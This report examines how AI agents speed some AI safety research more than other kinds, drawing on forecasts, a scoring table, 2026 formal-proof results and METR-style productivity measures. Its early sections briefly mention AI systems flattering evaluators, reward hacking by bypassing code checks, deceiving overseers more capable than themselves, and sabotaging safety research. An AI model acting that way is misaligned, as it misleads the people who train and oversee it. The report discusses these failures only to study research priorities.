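# How AI assistance changes which AI safety problems researchers work on

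## Which kinds of safety research AI speeds up

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A central part of it, AI alignment, concerns how to make these systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them, including systems that may one day exceed human abilities. Safety researchers now use AI in their own work, especially AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. Agents speed up some kinds of safety research a great deal and others much less, which gives researchers a reason to change what they work on. In this report, reallocation means a change in how researchers divide their time among problems because AI has made some of those problems easier to work on.

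A researcher with a week to spend might be choosing between two projects. The first is an experimental sweep, which repeats one experiment across eight models and fifty wordings of the prompt to measure how often language models give false answers under pressure. This might have taken her the whole week without an agent, but an agent can write the code in an afternoon, run all four hundred combinations overnight and have a table ready by morning. The second project is to define "deceptive", as applied to a model, precisely enough that a colleague could write a test for it and trust the test. The agent can produce twenty candidate definitions overnight, but no program can check which of them captures what people worry about. She has to think each one through, and she may reach Friday without an answer that persuades anyone else.

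### The hardest alignment problems

Developers train language models partly by rewarding outputs that people or automated tests rate highly, so the training can only be as good as the ratings. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists some ways weak evaluation can go wrong. An AI system may produce work that appeals to the evaluator's biases (sycophancy). It may cheat the test directly, for instance by bypassing the checks on its code (reward hacking). Or the evaluator may not know how to judge the output.

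These failures get worse as systems become more capable than the people who check them. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder investigation in which a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob could hardly have invented a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, he could easily have invented it, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

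One of the hardest alignment problems is how to oversee systems more capable than their overseers. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that extend human judgement with AI help, for example by splitting an evaluation into small tasks or by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Nobody knows how far these methods can extend human judgement. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task split up and AI debaters explaining the considerations on each side. Another hard problem is finding out what information a model has but leaves out of its answers, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge". A person who lacks that information cannot easily tell that it is missing. Problems like these differ from others in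 having no agreed test of success.

Errors can also do more harm in alignment than in most sciences. In ordinary AI development, developers can try again after reward hacking ruins a training run, but if it undermines a safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to use), they may discover the flaw only when the system does something catastrophic.

### How researchers judge results

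Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge "number-go-up" research mainly by whether an exact measurement improved. Much work on making AI more capable is of this kind, and the standard example is reducing a model's error in predicting internet text. Some alignment work is also of this kind, since a team can measure how often a model flatters its users or cheats on coding tests and then try to reduce that rate.

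Researchers in "normal science" ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was good, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes biology, physics, and a large part of alignment research, such as the 2025 experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned. He thinks people have a strong record of judging such work because experiments keep correcting their ideas. He also counts mathematics as normal science, since people have long been fairly good at telling whether a proof is right.

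"Conceptual research" deals with questions that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle by the time someone has to judge the answer, so people reach a view by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's typical examples are philosophy and forecasts of the far future. His examples in alignment include attempts to define an agent formally, the early proposals for scalable oversight, and the agenda for eliciting latent knowledge. Experts in these areas have wide, lasting disagreements, which he takes as a reason to distrust human evaluation there.

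Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how it can be evaluated, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Topics can also become partly empirical over time. Scalable oversight began as pure argument, but as models improved, researchers became able to run experiments on parts of it.

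Empirical research here means work that people judge mainly by running experiments on AI models, and conceptual research means work that they cannot judge mainly by experiment or formal proof. Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be easier to automate, and he would use it to help automate conceptual research. He is less sure that conceptual research will be harder for AI in practice. Current systems already seem to him better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and people can criticise an argument without waiting for an experiment to finish.

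### Which tasks suit AI

Carlsmith's kinds describe whole fields of work, but researchers spend their weeks on individual tasks. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note of 14 March 2026, the alignment researcher David Africa names five properties of a task that determine how soon AI can do it: how easily someone can check the output, how clearly the task is specified, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that type of work, and how many fields the task combines.

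Easy checking matters most directly, because a developer can train a model on any signal that a computer can produce, and a user can ask for a hundred attempts and keep one that passes. Clear specification leaves the agent less to guess. Fast feedback lets it find mistakes within minutes and fix them before they affect later work. Training data is plentiful for software but scarce for alignment, a young field with few experts who could say what good work looks like. The overnight sweep does well on nearly all of these properties, unlike the definition of "deceptive", which does badly on nearly all.

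Africa finds that the properties tend to cluster, and he groups research tasks into four categories. He calls the most mechanical one specified technical execution. It includes running a standard set of tests on a new model, implementing a published method, or training a sparse autoencoder (a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret) with settings someone else has chosen. He expected AI to almost fully automate this work, for most tasks that bear on alignment, within six to twelve months, or by March 2027 at the latest.

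Open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy or working out what a component inside a model represents, is next in difficulty. Africa's evidence on this work is mixed. He extrapolated from the measurements of METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He started from about 14.5 hours, a figure he thought somewhat too high, and assumed that it doubled every 129 days. This gave tasks of around two full days by October 2026 and four to five by April 2027. At that pace, people could hand over open-ended experimental work on machine learning by the middle of 2027, though not a full research cycle. But he also pointed to Google DeepMind's work on AI debate, which went slowly despite strong teams and access to automation. The obstacles were hard to foresee. For instance, the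 AI juries made correlated judgements, and the researchers lacked benchmarks to improve against.

Africa defined formalisation as turning a vague worry into a precise question that someone can answer. His examples included defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing, and stating what it would mean for one generation of a model to align the next. AI can propose many versions, but he did not expect it to replace the person who recognises the right one. He guessed that the gain would be about twofold, with no step change within eighteen months. The remaining category, conceptual and strategic judgement, covers decisions about which research directions deserve effort and how far to trust a model given scattered evidence. He suspected that AI would automate this category last, and he used the whole scheme to advise research funders.

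These forecasts are much better supported in some categories than in others. For specified execution, Africa cited several benchmarks that models had nearly saturated. For formalisation, he called the quantitative evidence thin and asked readers to tell him of any benchmark that measured it. For strategic judgement, his evidence was mostly that people who predicted the automation of experimental work had not claimed the same for deciding what to study. The twofold figure is therefore an informed guess, but the ordering of the categories is better supported because it follows from properties that anyone can inspect.

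### A score for each research area

One forecaster tried to quantify this ordering by asking which areas of AI research will first see AI speed up their progress tenfold. The forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that suit AI better, and took a weighted average. Feedback quality and freedom from compute limits had the most weight (2.5 each), followed by the share of engineering as opposed to insight (1.5), the length of tasks (1.0), economic incentive (0.5), the risk that AI systems sabotage the research (0.4) and available data (0.2).

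| Safety research area | Overall score | Feedback quality | Engineering rather than insight | Freedom from compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 | 3.62 | 7.56 | 7.62 |
| AI control | 5.78 | 4.38 | 6.06 | 8.12 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 3.88 | 4.56 | 7.88 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 3.88 | 5.00 | 6.75 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 10.00 |

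Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with serious harm such as a cyberattack. AI control means designing safeguards that hold even if a model works against its users, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Alignment theory comes last, and its 1.38 for feedback quality is the lowest feedback rating among the ten areas. The safety areas average 5.21, compared with 6.45 for the capabilities areas.

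Alignment theory suits present AI systems even less well than its overall score suggests. It needs almost no computing power, so it scores a perfect 10 for freedom from compute limits, and that factor supplies nearly three quarters of its total. But the factor measures how much extra labour would help an area if AI could supply that labour, not whether AI can. Without this factor, and with the other weights unchanged, alignment theory falls to 1.6, while dangerous-capability evaluations fall only to 5.2. Evaluations rank first partly because their tasks are short and much of the work is engineering. They rate lower than interpretability on feedback, because it is hard to tell whether a test of dangerous abilities has measured what it should.

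The numbers are rough averages of ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and one forecaster's own impressions after about a week's work, which get somewhat more weight. The forecaster warns that the results are sensitive to the choice of weights, and lists several things the model leaves out, including the possibility that researchers move from one area to another. If people leave alignment theory for evaluations because agents have made evaluations easier, the gap between the two areas will grow faster than expected from the scores alone, but it will shrink if they use the time they save to do more theory.

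### Formal mathematics in 2026

AI can help with theory as well as experiments, as mathematics showed in 2026. In March, Africa tentatively estimated that the automation of well-scoped mathematical work would trail that of experimental machine learning by six to twelve months, and he advised funders of theory to expect human researchers to remain essential for longer. The automation of mathematics then moved faster than he had estimated.

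The change came through formal proof. Mathematicians ordinarily write proofs to convince other experts. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps small enough for a computer to verify, usually in a programming language such as Lean. Writing formal proofs was slow and took expertise, and early attempts to have AI do it went badly. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, Meta published a paper that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but was full of mistakes. In early September, the AI company Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and outside experts agreed that the result was sound. By 9 November, the company reported that it could do this in 30 hours.

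AI has produced new theorems as well as formalising old ones. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 were a little over 9 per cent of the total. The company claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of them, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs.

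On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it. Few had expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

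None of this work is experimental, but it suits AI because a computer can easily check a proof, even one that nobody understands. At the start of December, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understood the argument. Theory as such was never the obstacle, and the forecaster's single rating for alignment theory obscures the fact that AI suits some parts of it better than others. If researchers have already stated a property of a debate protocol as a theorem, the search for a proof now resembles the overnight sweep far more than it did in 2025. It is unclear whether agents do as well on theorems from alignment as on famous problems, since alignment has no large body of formal mathematics to build on.

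Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone has typed in. People still have to confirm that the typed statement is the one they meant, and in October Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's release. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thought the code contained a valid solution. The Riemann Hypothesis posed less difficulty here because Mathlib already contained an agreed statement of it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

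A researcher who wants to define "deceptive" has nothing comparable to check her definition against. Once she has a definition, an AI agent may be able to prove a great deal about it, including results that show it is a bad definition. She still has to judge whether it describes the behaviour that worried her.

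## Why a speedup measured on fixed tasks misses a change of tasks

Suppose a research institute wants to know how much AI helps its safety researchers. It could time people on a fixed list of tasks with and without AI, then divide the time without AI by the time with it. This ratio is the fixed-task speedup. But a researcher who can now run four hundred experiments overnight may decide to run more experiments and spend less of her week trying to define "deceptive". The timings don't measure this change because the institute chose the tasks.

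The size of the speedup also depends on which tasks are on the list. A list of what researchers did before they had AI will include many tasks that AI barely affects. A list of what they do now will include work they took up because AI made it easy, so the speedup will be larger. On 8 May 2026, METR published a note on how these two speedups relate to how much more valuable the researchers' work has become, which is what the institute wants to know. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) supplied the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*.

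### Three measures of the gain

The old-task speedup is the fixed-task speedup on the mix of tasks people did before AI. The new-task speedup is the fixed-task speedup on the mix they choose once they have AI. The value gain is how many times more value people produce in the same working time once they can rearrange their tasks. METR calls all three "uplift".

Let t₀ be the time a task takes without AI and t₁ the time it takes with AI. Let x₀ be how many of each task a person chooses to do before AI, and x₁ how many she chooses afterwards. Multiplying time by quantity for each task and adding up the results (written Σ) gives the total time for a mix of tasks. If u(x) is the value of a mix x, then:

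- old-task speedup = Σt₀x₀ ÷ Σt₁x₀
- new-task speedup = Σt₀x₁ ÷ Σt₁x₁
- value gain = u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀)

Value here means whatever the person is trying to get the most of, such as profit or the number of papers she produces.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but makes no difference to documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

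Her old tasks used to take eight hours and would now take six, so her old-task speedup is 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33 per cent. Her new tasks take eight hours and would once have taken twelve, so her new-task speedup is 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50 per cent. Her value gain depends on what the work is worth to her, which METR supposes is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. That value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41 per cent.

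The engineer has not moved any hours from documents to pull requests, because under this formula an equal split of her time is best however long each task takes. The three measures still differ, because the same four hours now produce twice as many pull requests. If pull requests were a better substitute for documents (a higher elasticity of substitution), she would move hours towards them, and the new-task speedup would be even larger.

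### Why the value gain lies between the two speedups

The proof assumes that the engineer always picks the most valuable mix of tasks that fits into her day, and that value scales with quantity, so that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The square-root formula satisfies the second assumption.

To see that the value gain is at least as large as the old-task speedup, consider a day on which she has AI.

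1. Her old mix of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours.
2. In eight hours she could therefore do that mix 8 ÷ 6 times over, which comes to five and a third of each.
3. Because value scales with quantity, this would be worth 8 ÷ 6 times as much as her old day.
4. She could have done this and chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so her actual day must be worth at least as much.

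The other half of the proof starts from a day before she had AI.

1. Her new mix of four documents and eight pull requests would have taken twelve hours.
2. In eight hours she could have done two thirds of it.
3. That would have been worth two thirds as much as her new day.
4. She could have done this and chose four of each instead, so her old day must have been worth at least two thirds of her new one. Her new day is therefore worth at most one and a half times her old one, and one and a half is the new-task speedup.

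Neither half used the square-root formula or relied on there being only two tasks. In symbols, if S is the old-task speedup, then S copies of x₀ fit into a day with AI, so u(x₁) is at least S × u(x₀). If N is the new-task speedup, then a fraction 1/N of x₁ fits into a day without AI, so u(x₀) is at least u(x₁)/N. Together these give:

old-task speedup ≤ value gain ≤ new-task speedup

Economists have known an equivalent result about prices for a century. One way to measure inflation is to take the basket of goods people bought last year and calculate how much its cost has risen. This tends to overstate the rise in the cost of living, because people switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. Using this year's basket instead tends to understate it. In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs defined the true change in the cost of living as the change in the least money a person needs to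 keep the same standard of living. He showed that each basket bounds a version of this change from one side. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, credits the two-sided result to a 1926 paper by Konüs and Byushgens.

If hours replace money and tasks replace goods, the old-task speedup is the reciprocal of the old-basket price index, and the new-task speedup is the reciprocal of the new-basket index. When the two price indices are close together, Diewert recommends their geometric mean (the square root of their product) as an estimate of the true change. For the engineer, the geometric mean of the two speedups, √(1.33 × 1.5) ≈ 1.41, is exactly the value gain. Diewert proves that the geometric mean is exact for a family of value formulas that includes METR's square root.

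### Why the gap widens as AI improves

In a second example, METR supposes that a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, and that AI brings the pull request down to one hour. The engineer again divides her day equally, so she goes from four documents and four fifths of a pull request to four of each. The three measures are now 67, 124 and 200 per cent. The same calculation extends to larger speedups:

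| Speedup on pull requests | Old-task speedup | Value gain | New-task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 10 times | +82% | +216% | +450% |
| 100 times | +98% | +900% | +4,950% |

The old-task speedup will always be less than twofold, because half of the old eight-hour day went on documents, which AI does not speed up, so the old mix of tasks will always take at least four hours. The new-task speedup has no such limit, because each extra pull request adds the full time it would have taken before AI. The gain in value lies between the two speedups, but the range becomes so wide that they give little indication of where the gain falls.

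The same arithmetic applies to a safety researcher who used to divide her week equally between experiments and conceptual work. When AI made experiments somewhat faster, the measured speedup hardly depended on which tasks an evaluator timed. If agents can do nearly all the work of an experimental sweep, as Africa expected of the most mechanical tasks, an evaluator could correctly measure a speedup of nearly two times on the tasks from her old week and perhaps fifty times on the tasks from her new week.

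### Cadillac tasks

The new-task speedup misleads most when people take up work only because AI has made it faster. METR calls these Cadillac tasks, and the time AI saves on them far exceeds what they are worth. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), the January draft that preceded METR's note, compares AI to an invention that lowers the price of a Cadillac, a luxury car, to that of a Toyota. A Toyota owner who switches to a Cadillac gets a better car for the same money, but she is not richer by the difference between the old prices.

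Cunningham and Whitfill use a demand curve to explain the problem. The curve shows how many times a person would do a task depending on how long it takes. They assume here that an hour of free time is always worth the same, so that gains can be expressed in hours. If the time per repetition falls from t₀ to t₁ a minute at a time, each minute removed saves the person one minute on every repetition she does at that length, and she does more repetitions as the task gets shorter. These savings add up to the area under the demand curve between t₁ and t₀, which is her true gain.

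The two time measures replace this area with rectangles. The old-task rectangle is the fall in time per task multiplied by x₀, the number of tasks she did at the start, so it leaves out the gain from tasks she added as the time fell. The new-task rectangle is the same fall multiplied by x₁, the number she does at the end, as though she would have done that many at the old time per task. For a Cadillac task, x₀ is about zero and x₁ is large, because the demand curve is L-shaped: she does almost none until the time per task is very low, and then the number rises sharply. The old-task rectangle is almost empty, and the new-task rectangle can exceed the true gain by any factor.

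Suppose a personal app used to take 100 hours to build and now takes half an hour, and someone who had never built one builds four. Multiplying the time saved per app by the number of apps gives 4 × 99.5, or 398 hours. But if she would have been willing to work at most one hour for each app, she gains half an hour on each, or two hours in all.

One of the two METR researchers similarly began to build personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had also cut the time, but not by enough for him to bother. Work that would have taken him months now takes minutes, and he and his co-author accept that this can feel like a huge increase in productivity. But they argue that he had done almost no personal software development before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little to him compared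 with the time they would have taken.

Economists meet the same difficulty when a product is new, since it has no earlier price to compare with. According to Diewert, John Hicks proposed in 1940 using the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. For a task, the equivalent is the most time someone would have been willing to spend on it. Measured against that maximum, the apps in the invented example saved two hours. Timing the work isn't enough to find the maximum. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial delay to each task and observing which ones they drop.

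Some evidence suggests that such tasks are common. In February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR compared this with the time the staff member spent actively typing to the agent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person. One staff member looked through eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them existed only because of AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47 per cent of the time the eight would have taken without AI, so nearly half of the apparent saving was on work this person would not otherwise have done.

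METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly for this reason. The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding four times faster and four hours in meetings. The speedup over the whole day is only 2.5. That figure is still a new-task speedup, so the gain in value is even smaller if some of the coding was Cadillac work. The staff member with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, but METR could not tell whether the extra tasks were worth much.

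Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times more productive while measured national productivity has grown only modestly. When METR asked 349 technical workers directly about the value of their work, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt that the true gain was even that large.

### Estimates from chatbot use

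The same problem can affect estimates for a whole economy. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional and how long users had spent on them with Claude's help. On average the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes, and Claude cut the time by about 80 per cent, a fivefold speedup. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and weighted the tasks by time and pay. They calculated that US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 per cent a year if the whole economy took ten years to adopt current AI.

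METR restates the result as a single gain of roughly 17 per cent. People regularly use Claude for about 11 per cent of O*NET tasks, weighted by pay, and 0.11 times the natural logarithm of 5 is about 0.177. The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation in economics. The calculation assumes that when a task takes less time, people do proportionally more of it, so their total time on it stays the same. The engineer with her documents and pull requests behaves this way, and the formula gives her value gain exactly, since half the logarithm of 2 is the logarithm of 1.41.

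This estimate weights tasks by the work people did before AI, which by itself would probably make it too low, like a speedup measured on old tasks. But the fivefold speedup comes from requests that people chose to bring to Claude, which belong to the new mix of tasks. An estimate that combines old weights with new-task speedups may be too high or too low. METR thinks this one is probably too high, because each O*NET task is a group of many different tasks.

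One O*NET task for translators, for example, is to read written materials such as legal documents, scientific works or news reports and rewrite them in another language. Suppose a translator spends twenty hours a week on this task, all of it on contracts, which AI does not speed up because she has to check them line by line. Once she has a chatbot, she spends eighteen hours on contracts and two on news articles, which would have taken her ten hours before and which she had never thought worth doing. Her total time on the task has not changed, but her chatbot conversations are all about news articles, which she translates five times faster. Applying that figure to the whole task would greatly overstate her productivity gain. Her old-task speedup is 1, since she does contracts no faster. Her new-task speedup is 1.4, since the work she now does in 20 hours would have taken 28 without the chatbot.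 Her value gain is therefore between zero and 40 per cent.

METR points out that, with enough switching of this kind, the speedup on the requests in the logs could be arbitrarily large while the gain in value is arbitrarily small. Nobody has yet measured how much switching happens within each O*NET task, so METR's argument rests on what seems plausible about ordinary work.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledged that people probably bring Claude the tasks it does best, that they had not counted the time users spent checking or finishing the work outside the chat, and that earlier randomised trials had mostly found smaller savings. In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with adjustments. Discounting tasks by how often Claude succeeded at them lowered the estimated extra growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. Different assumptions about how easily workers can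 replace one task with another moved it to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or to between 2.2 and 2.6. The calculation still used a single speedup for each O*NET task, so none of these adjustments accounts for switching within a task.

### When the ordering fails

The inequality holds for a person who chooses her tasks to maximize whatever the evaluator measures and who knows how much AI speeds up each one. Otherwise, the value gain can fall outside the range between the two speedups, and the new-task speedup can even be smaller than the old-task one. The usual order of price indexes can also be reversed. According to the National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), people often claim that the old-basket index must exceed the new-basket index, which is usually true in practice but not necessarily so.

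METR notes that people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, which may differ from how much it does help. A researcher might believe that an agent makes her literature reviews much faster when she actually spends most of the saved time correcting them. If she moves hours to literature reviews from experiments, which the agent does speed up, AI will help her less on her new mix of tasks than it would have on her old one. In this case, the proof fails at the fourth step of its first half, where her choice of the new mix is supposed to show that it is worth at least as much as more of the old one.

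People also choose tasks with the future in mind. Suppose that METR's engineer expects AI to become good at writing documents within months. To prepare, she moves two of her four pull-request hours into writing documents with AI, although it does not yet save her any time there. She now produces six documents and four pull requests a day. Without AI this would have taken ten hours, so her new-task speedup is 25 per cent, while her old-task speedup is still 33 per cent. The value of her day has risen by only 22 per cent by the square-root formula, less than either speedup. The practice may well be a good investment, but measuring only that day leaves out the return. Diewert describes a similar problem with households that stock up during sales, and he advises measuring over a month or a quarter instead of a day.

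The assumption that value scales with quantity is a strong one for research, because researchers usually learn less from the tenth experimental sweep on a question than from the first. Cunningham and Whitfill therefore also define the value gain in terms of time, as how much longer it would take to achieve the same value without AI. Part of the inequality holds under this definition even if value does not scale. The old-task speedup is still a lower limit on the gain at the level of value a researcher reached before AI, and the new-task speedup is still an upper limit on the gain at the level she reaches with it. Without scaling, however, the two gains may differ, so the inequality no longer places a single value gain between the two speedups.

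There is also no agreed way to divide work into tasks. If a researcher used to test two wordings of a prompt and now tests fifty, an evaluator could call this the same task done more thoroughly or count forty-eight new tasks. The second choice gives a much larger new-task speedup for the same week of work. Task times are also harder to measure when people do several tasks at once, as METR (2026) found in trials where many developers had agents working on different tasks at the same time.

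Diewert concedes that households may not have consistent preferences or spend their money optimally, but answers that they still buy more of a product when its price falls a long way, which is the behaviour the theory formalises. Researchers probably also do more of the work that AI speeds up, even if they do not divide their time perfectly. But the inequality measures value by whatever goal the researchers have. A researcher who wants to publish as many papers as possible may gain a lot by that standard while contributing less to the problems that her field most needs to solve.

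## When cheaper experiments draw researchers away from conceptual work

METR's engineer still spent half her day on documents after AI halved the time a pull request took. Another engineer might have moved hours into pull requests because they had become quicker, or out of them because she could now finish enough sooner. Which way people move depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one kind of work can replace another in producing a result. When it is above 1, the two kinds are substitutes. For example, a reader who just wants more findings about language models may accept ten extra experiments in place of one clearer definition. When it is below 1, they are complements, and more of one adds little without more of the other, as when researchers take four hundred measurements of deception before anyone has settled what counts as deception.

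### A forty-hour example

The following example is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. A safety researcher has 40 hours. A conceptual analysis takes her 10 hours with or without AI. An experimental sweep takes 10 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If she completes C analyses and E sweeps, the value of her work is

value = (C^r + E^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

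and s is the elasticity of substitution. At s = 1 the exponent r is zero and the formula breaks down, but as s approaches 1 the value gains it yields approach those of METR's square-root formula, √(C × E).

She gets the most value from her 40 hours when the last hour on each kind of work adds the same amount, since otherwise she could gain by moving an hour from one to the other. With this formula, she does that by dividing her hours in proportion to t^(1−s), where t is the time one task of that kind takes. Before AI, both kinds of task take 10 hours, so she spends 20 hours on each whatever s is, and completes two analyses and two sweeps.

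With AI, t is still 10 for an analysis but falls to 2 for a sweep. If s = 2, the ratio of her time on conceptual work to her time on sweeps is 1/10 to 1/2, or one hour to five. If s = 1, the ratio is 1 to 1, so her time stays evenly split. If s = 0.5, the ratio is √10 to √2, so she spends more than two hours on conceptual work for every hour on sweeps.

| With AI | s = 2 | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
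| Hours on conceptual work (20 before AI) | 6.7 | 20 | 27.6 |
| Analyses completed (2 before AI) | 0.67 | 2 | 2.76 |
| Sweeps completed (2 before AI) | 16.7 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Old-task speedup | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Value gain | 3.0 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| New-task speedup | 4.33 | 3.0 | 2.24 |

The old-task speedup is 1.67 in every column because her old week of two analyses and two sweeps used to take 40 hours and now takes 24. An evaluator who timed her on those four tasks would get this same figure whether she had cut her conceptual work by two thirds or increased it by more than a third.

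With AI, a sweep takes a fifth as long as it did, relative to an analysis. The number of sweeps the researcher runs for each analysis therefore rises from 1 to 5^s, which is 25 when s = 2, 5 when s = 1 and about 2.2 when s = 0.5. Even when s = 0.5, she runs three times as many sweeps as before, but they take fewer hours in total. She spends the hours she saves on analyses, which now limit the value of the sweeps.

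### Estimating the elasticity

Cunningham's early draft contains a formula that leads straight from the elasticity to the value gain. If people spent a share a of their time on tasks that AI now makes β times faster, Cunningham puts the gain at

value gain = ((1 − a) + a × β^(s−1))^(1/(s−1))

With a = 0.5 and β = 5, this gives the gains in the table. An estimate can depend heavily on s. METR assumed an elasticity of s = 1 when it restated Anthropic's estimate from chatbot use as a gain of roughly 17 per cent. The same inputs give about 44 per cent if s = 2 and 13 per cent if s = 0.5.

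Cunningham also warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the time savings are large. A researcher might replace some analysis with her first few quick sweeps but none with her hundredth. He prefers to trace the whole demand curve, which requires much more data than a single before-and-after comparison.

The elasticity matters less when an evaluator knows how much people produce. In July, METR considered Anthropic researchers who had spent half their time coding before AI and who now produced eight times as much code. An elasticity of 1 gave a value gain of 2.83, and elasticities from 0.5 to 2 gave gains between 2.75 and 2.91. With an elasticity of 2, eight times as much code implies that AI made coding about 4.8 times faster, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it implies about 23 times faster. The value gain changes little because the effects of the lower elasticity and the larger speedup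 nearly cancel.

That calculation treats all code alike. When METR assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the gain fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. METR also noted that AI may write wordier code, in which case eight times the code would be less than eight times the work. It added that the gain could be higher if AI helps with anything besides code.

Researchers' first-hand accounts are mixed. In *Five Thoughts on Agentic Research*, Kinsella describes using AI agents on a project covering 1.4 million parliamentary transcripts. He compares the effect to the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource once it becomes cheaper that their total spending on it rises. Because agents made ideas easier to test, he expected researchers to test far more of them and to spend hours launching more agents instead of saving time. Researchers behave this way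 when s is above 1.

*What comes with cheap math?* describes nearly the opposite experience. A researcher who used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop mathematical results, and Lean to check them, found their attention shifting from the mathematics itself to intuitions. The researcher could not confidently say that this was faster than the old way of working. An elasticity below 1 would produce this shift, although people may also turn to intuitions because they have to supervise the agent. Neither account includes a record of hours, so they illustrate the two cases but don't show which is more common.

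### When the field needs something different

So far the researcher has maximised the value of her work by a single standard. Suppose now that her career depends on how many papers she publishes, and that a sweep can fill a paper about as well as an analysis. She then chooses as though s = 2 and completes 16.7 sweeps and two thirds of an analysis.

Suppose also that progress on the problem needs both kinds of work, with an elasticity of 0.5, so the value formula becomes 1 ÷ (1/C + 1/E). Before AI, progress was 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1. It is now 1 ÷ (1/0.67 + 1/16.7) = 0.64, a fall of more than a third, even though no task has become slower and, by her own standard, she has tripled the value of her week. If she had kept her old hours, progress would have risen to 1.67, and the best division of her time would have raised it to 1.91.

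Several assumptions drive this result, and changing any one of them can reverse it.

| Change to the example | Progress (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 |
| AI makes sweeps ten times faster | 0.36 |
| AI makes sweeps only twice as fast | 1.07 |
| Progress has an elasticity of 1 | 1.67 |
| Half of all researchers do only conceptual work | 1.82 |
| AI also halves the time for an analysis | 1.97 |

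A small speedup for sweeps helps, because the researcher moves only a few hours away from conceptual work and the extra experiments make up for them. Progress drops below its old level once sweeps become more than about 2.4 times faster, and it keeps falling as AI improves because she spends less and less time on the conceptual work that limits it.

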